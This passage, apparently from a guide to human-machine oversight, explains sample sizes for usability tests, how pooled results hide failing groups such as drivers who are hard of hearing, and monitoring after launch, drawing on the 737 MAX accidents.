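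n ≥ ln(0.05) ÷ ln(p)

For p = 0.99 it gives 299 people.

Requiring that no one fail is harsh, because a design with which 99 per cent of people succeed would pass a test of 59 people only 55 per cent of the time. A larger test that allows a few failures gives the same confidence and rejects fewer good designs.

| Failures allowed | People needed to show 95% success | People needed to show 99% success |
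|---|---|---|
| 0 | 59 | 299 |
| 1 | 93 | 473 |
| 2 | 124 | 628 |

With 124 people and two failures allowed, the same good design would pass 87 per cent of the time. The designer must choose the row before testing begins, because someone who starts with 59 people, sees a failure and then adds 34 more has given the design two chances to pass, which lowers the confidence below 95 per cent.

Testing six people on ten failures each is no substitute for testing 60 people, because a person who is slow once will probably be slow again, and participants are no longer surprised after the first failure. An employer with only 30 overseers can test all of them. The remaining uncertainty is about how much each person varies from day to day, and repeated tests are the right way to reduce that uncertainty.

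By this standard, the three to five crews that GAMA recommends are very few. Even if all five crews succeed, the true failure rate could still be as high as 45 per cent. But small tests often expose common problems. A flaw that affects one crew in three has an 87 per cent chance of appearing at least once in five crews, while one that affects one crew in twenty has only a 23 per cent chance. A sensible plan is to test a handful of varied people early, to fix the obvious flaws, and the larger sample at the end, to measure the remaining failure rate.

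### How a pooled result hides a failing group

Suppose a tenth of a car's drivers are hard of hearing, and 30 per cent of them miss the car's request to take over, compared with 1 per cent of other drivers. The overall failure rate is 0.1 × 30 + 0.9 × 1, or 3.9 per cent, so the car meets a target of 95 per cent success even though nearly a third of drivers who are hard of hearing miss the request.

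A random sample may not reveal the problem. Among 59 people, about six would be hard of hearing, and there is a 12 per cent chance that all six would succeed. To show 95 per cent success in this group, the designer needs to test 59 people who are hard of hearing.

Testing every group this way soon becomes expensive. Four separate groups need 236 people, although someone who is both a new driver and hard of hearing can count in two groups. More groups also mean more false alarms. If the true success rate in each of four groups is 99 per cent, the chance of seeing no failures in any of them is only 9 per cent. The designer should therefore name in advance the few groups with a specific reason to struggle, test these fully, and treat surprising results in other groups as a reason to test again.

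### Checks in service

A test before launch can't reproduce years of ordinary use, so the designer has to keep measuring after launch. Aviation has been slow to do this. The Department of Transportation found that the FAA lacked figures on how pilots react to abnormal situations, according to AVweb's *DOT’s Third FAA Review Suggests ‘Lessons Learned’ From 737 Max*. MITRE, a US research organisation, has since used data from 30 million flights to show that such measurements are possible. The 2020 review committee recommended that manufacturers tell airlines the assumptions behind their safety assessments and check those assumptions against the airlines' experience. In reply, the FAA (2022) promised to evaluate its existing rules and policy on how people and machines interact.

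Cars and office software can record every request and response, which makes these checks easier. The triggers in the table are proposals, and a designer should set the exact figures before launch.

| Check | What to record | Result that should trigger a redesign |
|---|---|---|
| Slowest response times | Time to respond to each request, including requests that nobody answered | Clearly more late responses than the design allows, such as 18 in 1,000 instead of 10 |
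| Missed test faults | Misses by person and by kind of fault | Overseers in general catch a particular kind of fault less often than the design requires |
| Overrides | Whether each override was right, and wrong outputs that nobody overrode | Overseers let through more wrong outputs than in the test, or most overrides turn out to be mistakes |
| Near misses | Cases in which only the fallback or luck prevented harm | A single case that contradicts an assumption in the safety assessment |
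| Changes in who uses it | Share of users in each group | A new group joins, or a weak group grows enough to push expected failures over the limit |

The first trigger allows for random variation. If 1 per cent of responses are late on average, 1,000 requests will produce 18 or more late responses only about 1 per cent of the time. The designer should also apply this trigger to each group separately, for the same reason as in the test.

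Someone who misses many planted faults usually needs training or different work, but when many people miss the same fault, the display or the task is the more likely cause. The number of overrides may fall because the system has improved or because people have stopped checking, and only an audit of randomly chosen cases can show which.

The first Lion Air flight was the kind of near miss that should trigger a redesign, because the crew did not respond as Boeing had assumed. In the NTSB's account, the captain told an engineer about three warnings but not about the repeated nose-down movement. The same aircraft crashed on its next flight. Near-miss reports should therefore record what the machine did and what the person tried, as well as which warnings appeared.

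After that crash, the FAA ordered a change to the flight manual, which told pilots to use the cutout switches and leave them off. In December 2018 it assessed the risk and let the aircraft keep flying, according to The Columbian's *Independent report recommends changes after FAA’s faulty 737 MAX risk assessment*. Three months later a second aircraft crashed, even though its crew had apparently used the switches. When an event shows that people don't respond as the design assumes, adding an instruction just relies on another untested assumption about how they will respond.

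Changes in the user population are easy to overlook because the machine stays the same. Suppose the car with the inaudible warning becomes popular with older buyers, and the share of its drivers who are hard of hearing rises from 10 to 30 per cent. The overall failure rate then rises from 3.9 to 9.7 per cent, and the car no longer meets its target. A carmaker that tracks who buys its cars can anticipate this and add a vibrating seat before the late responses appear in its records.
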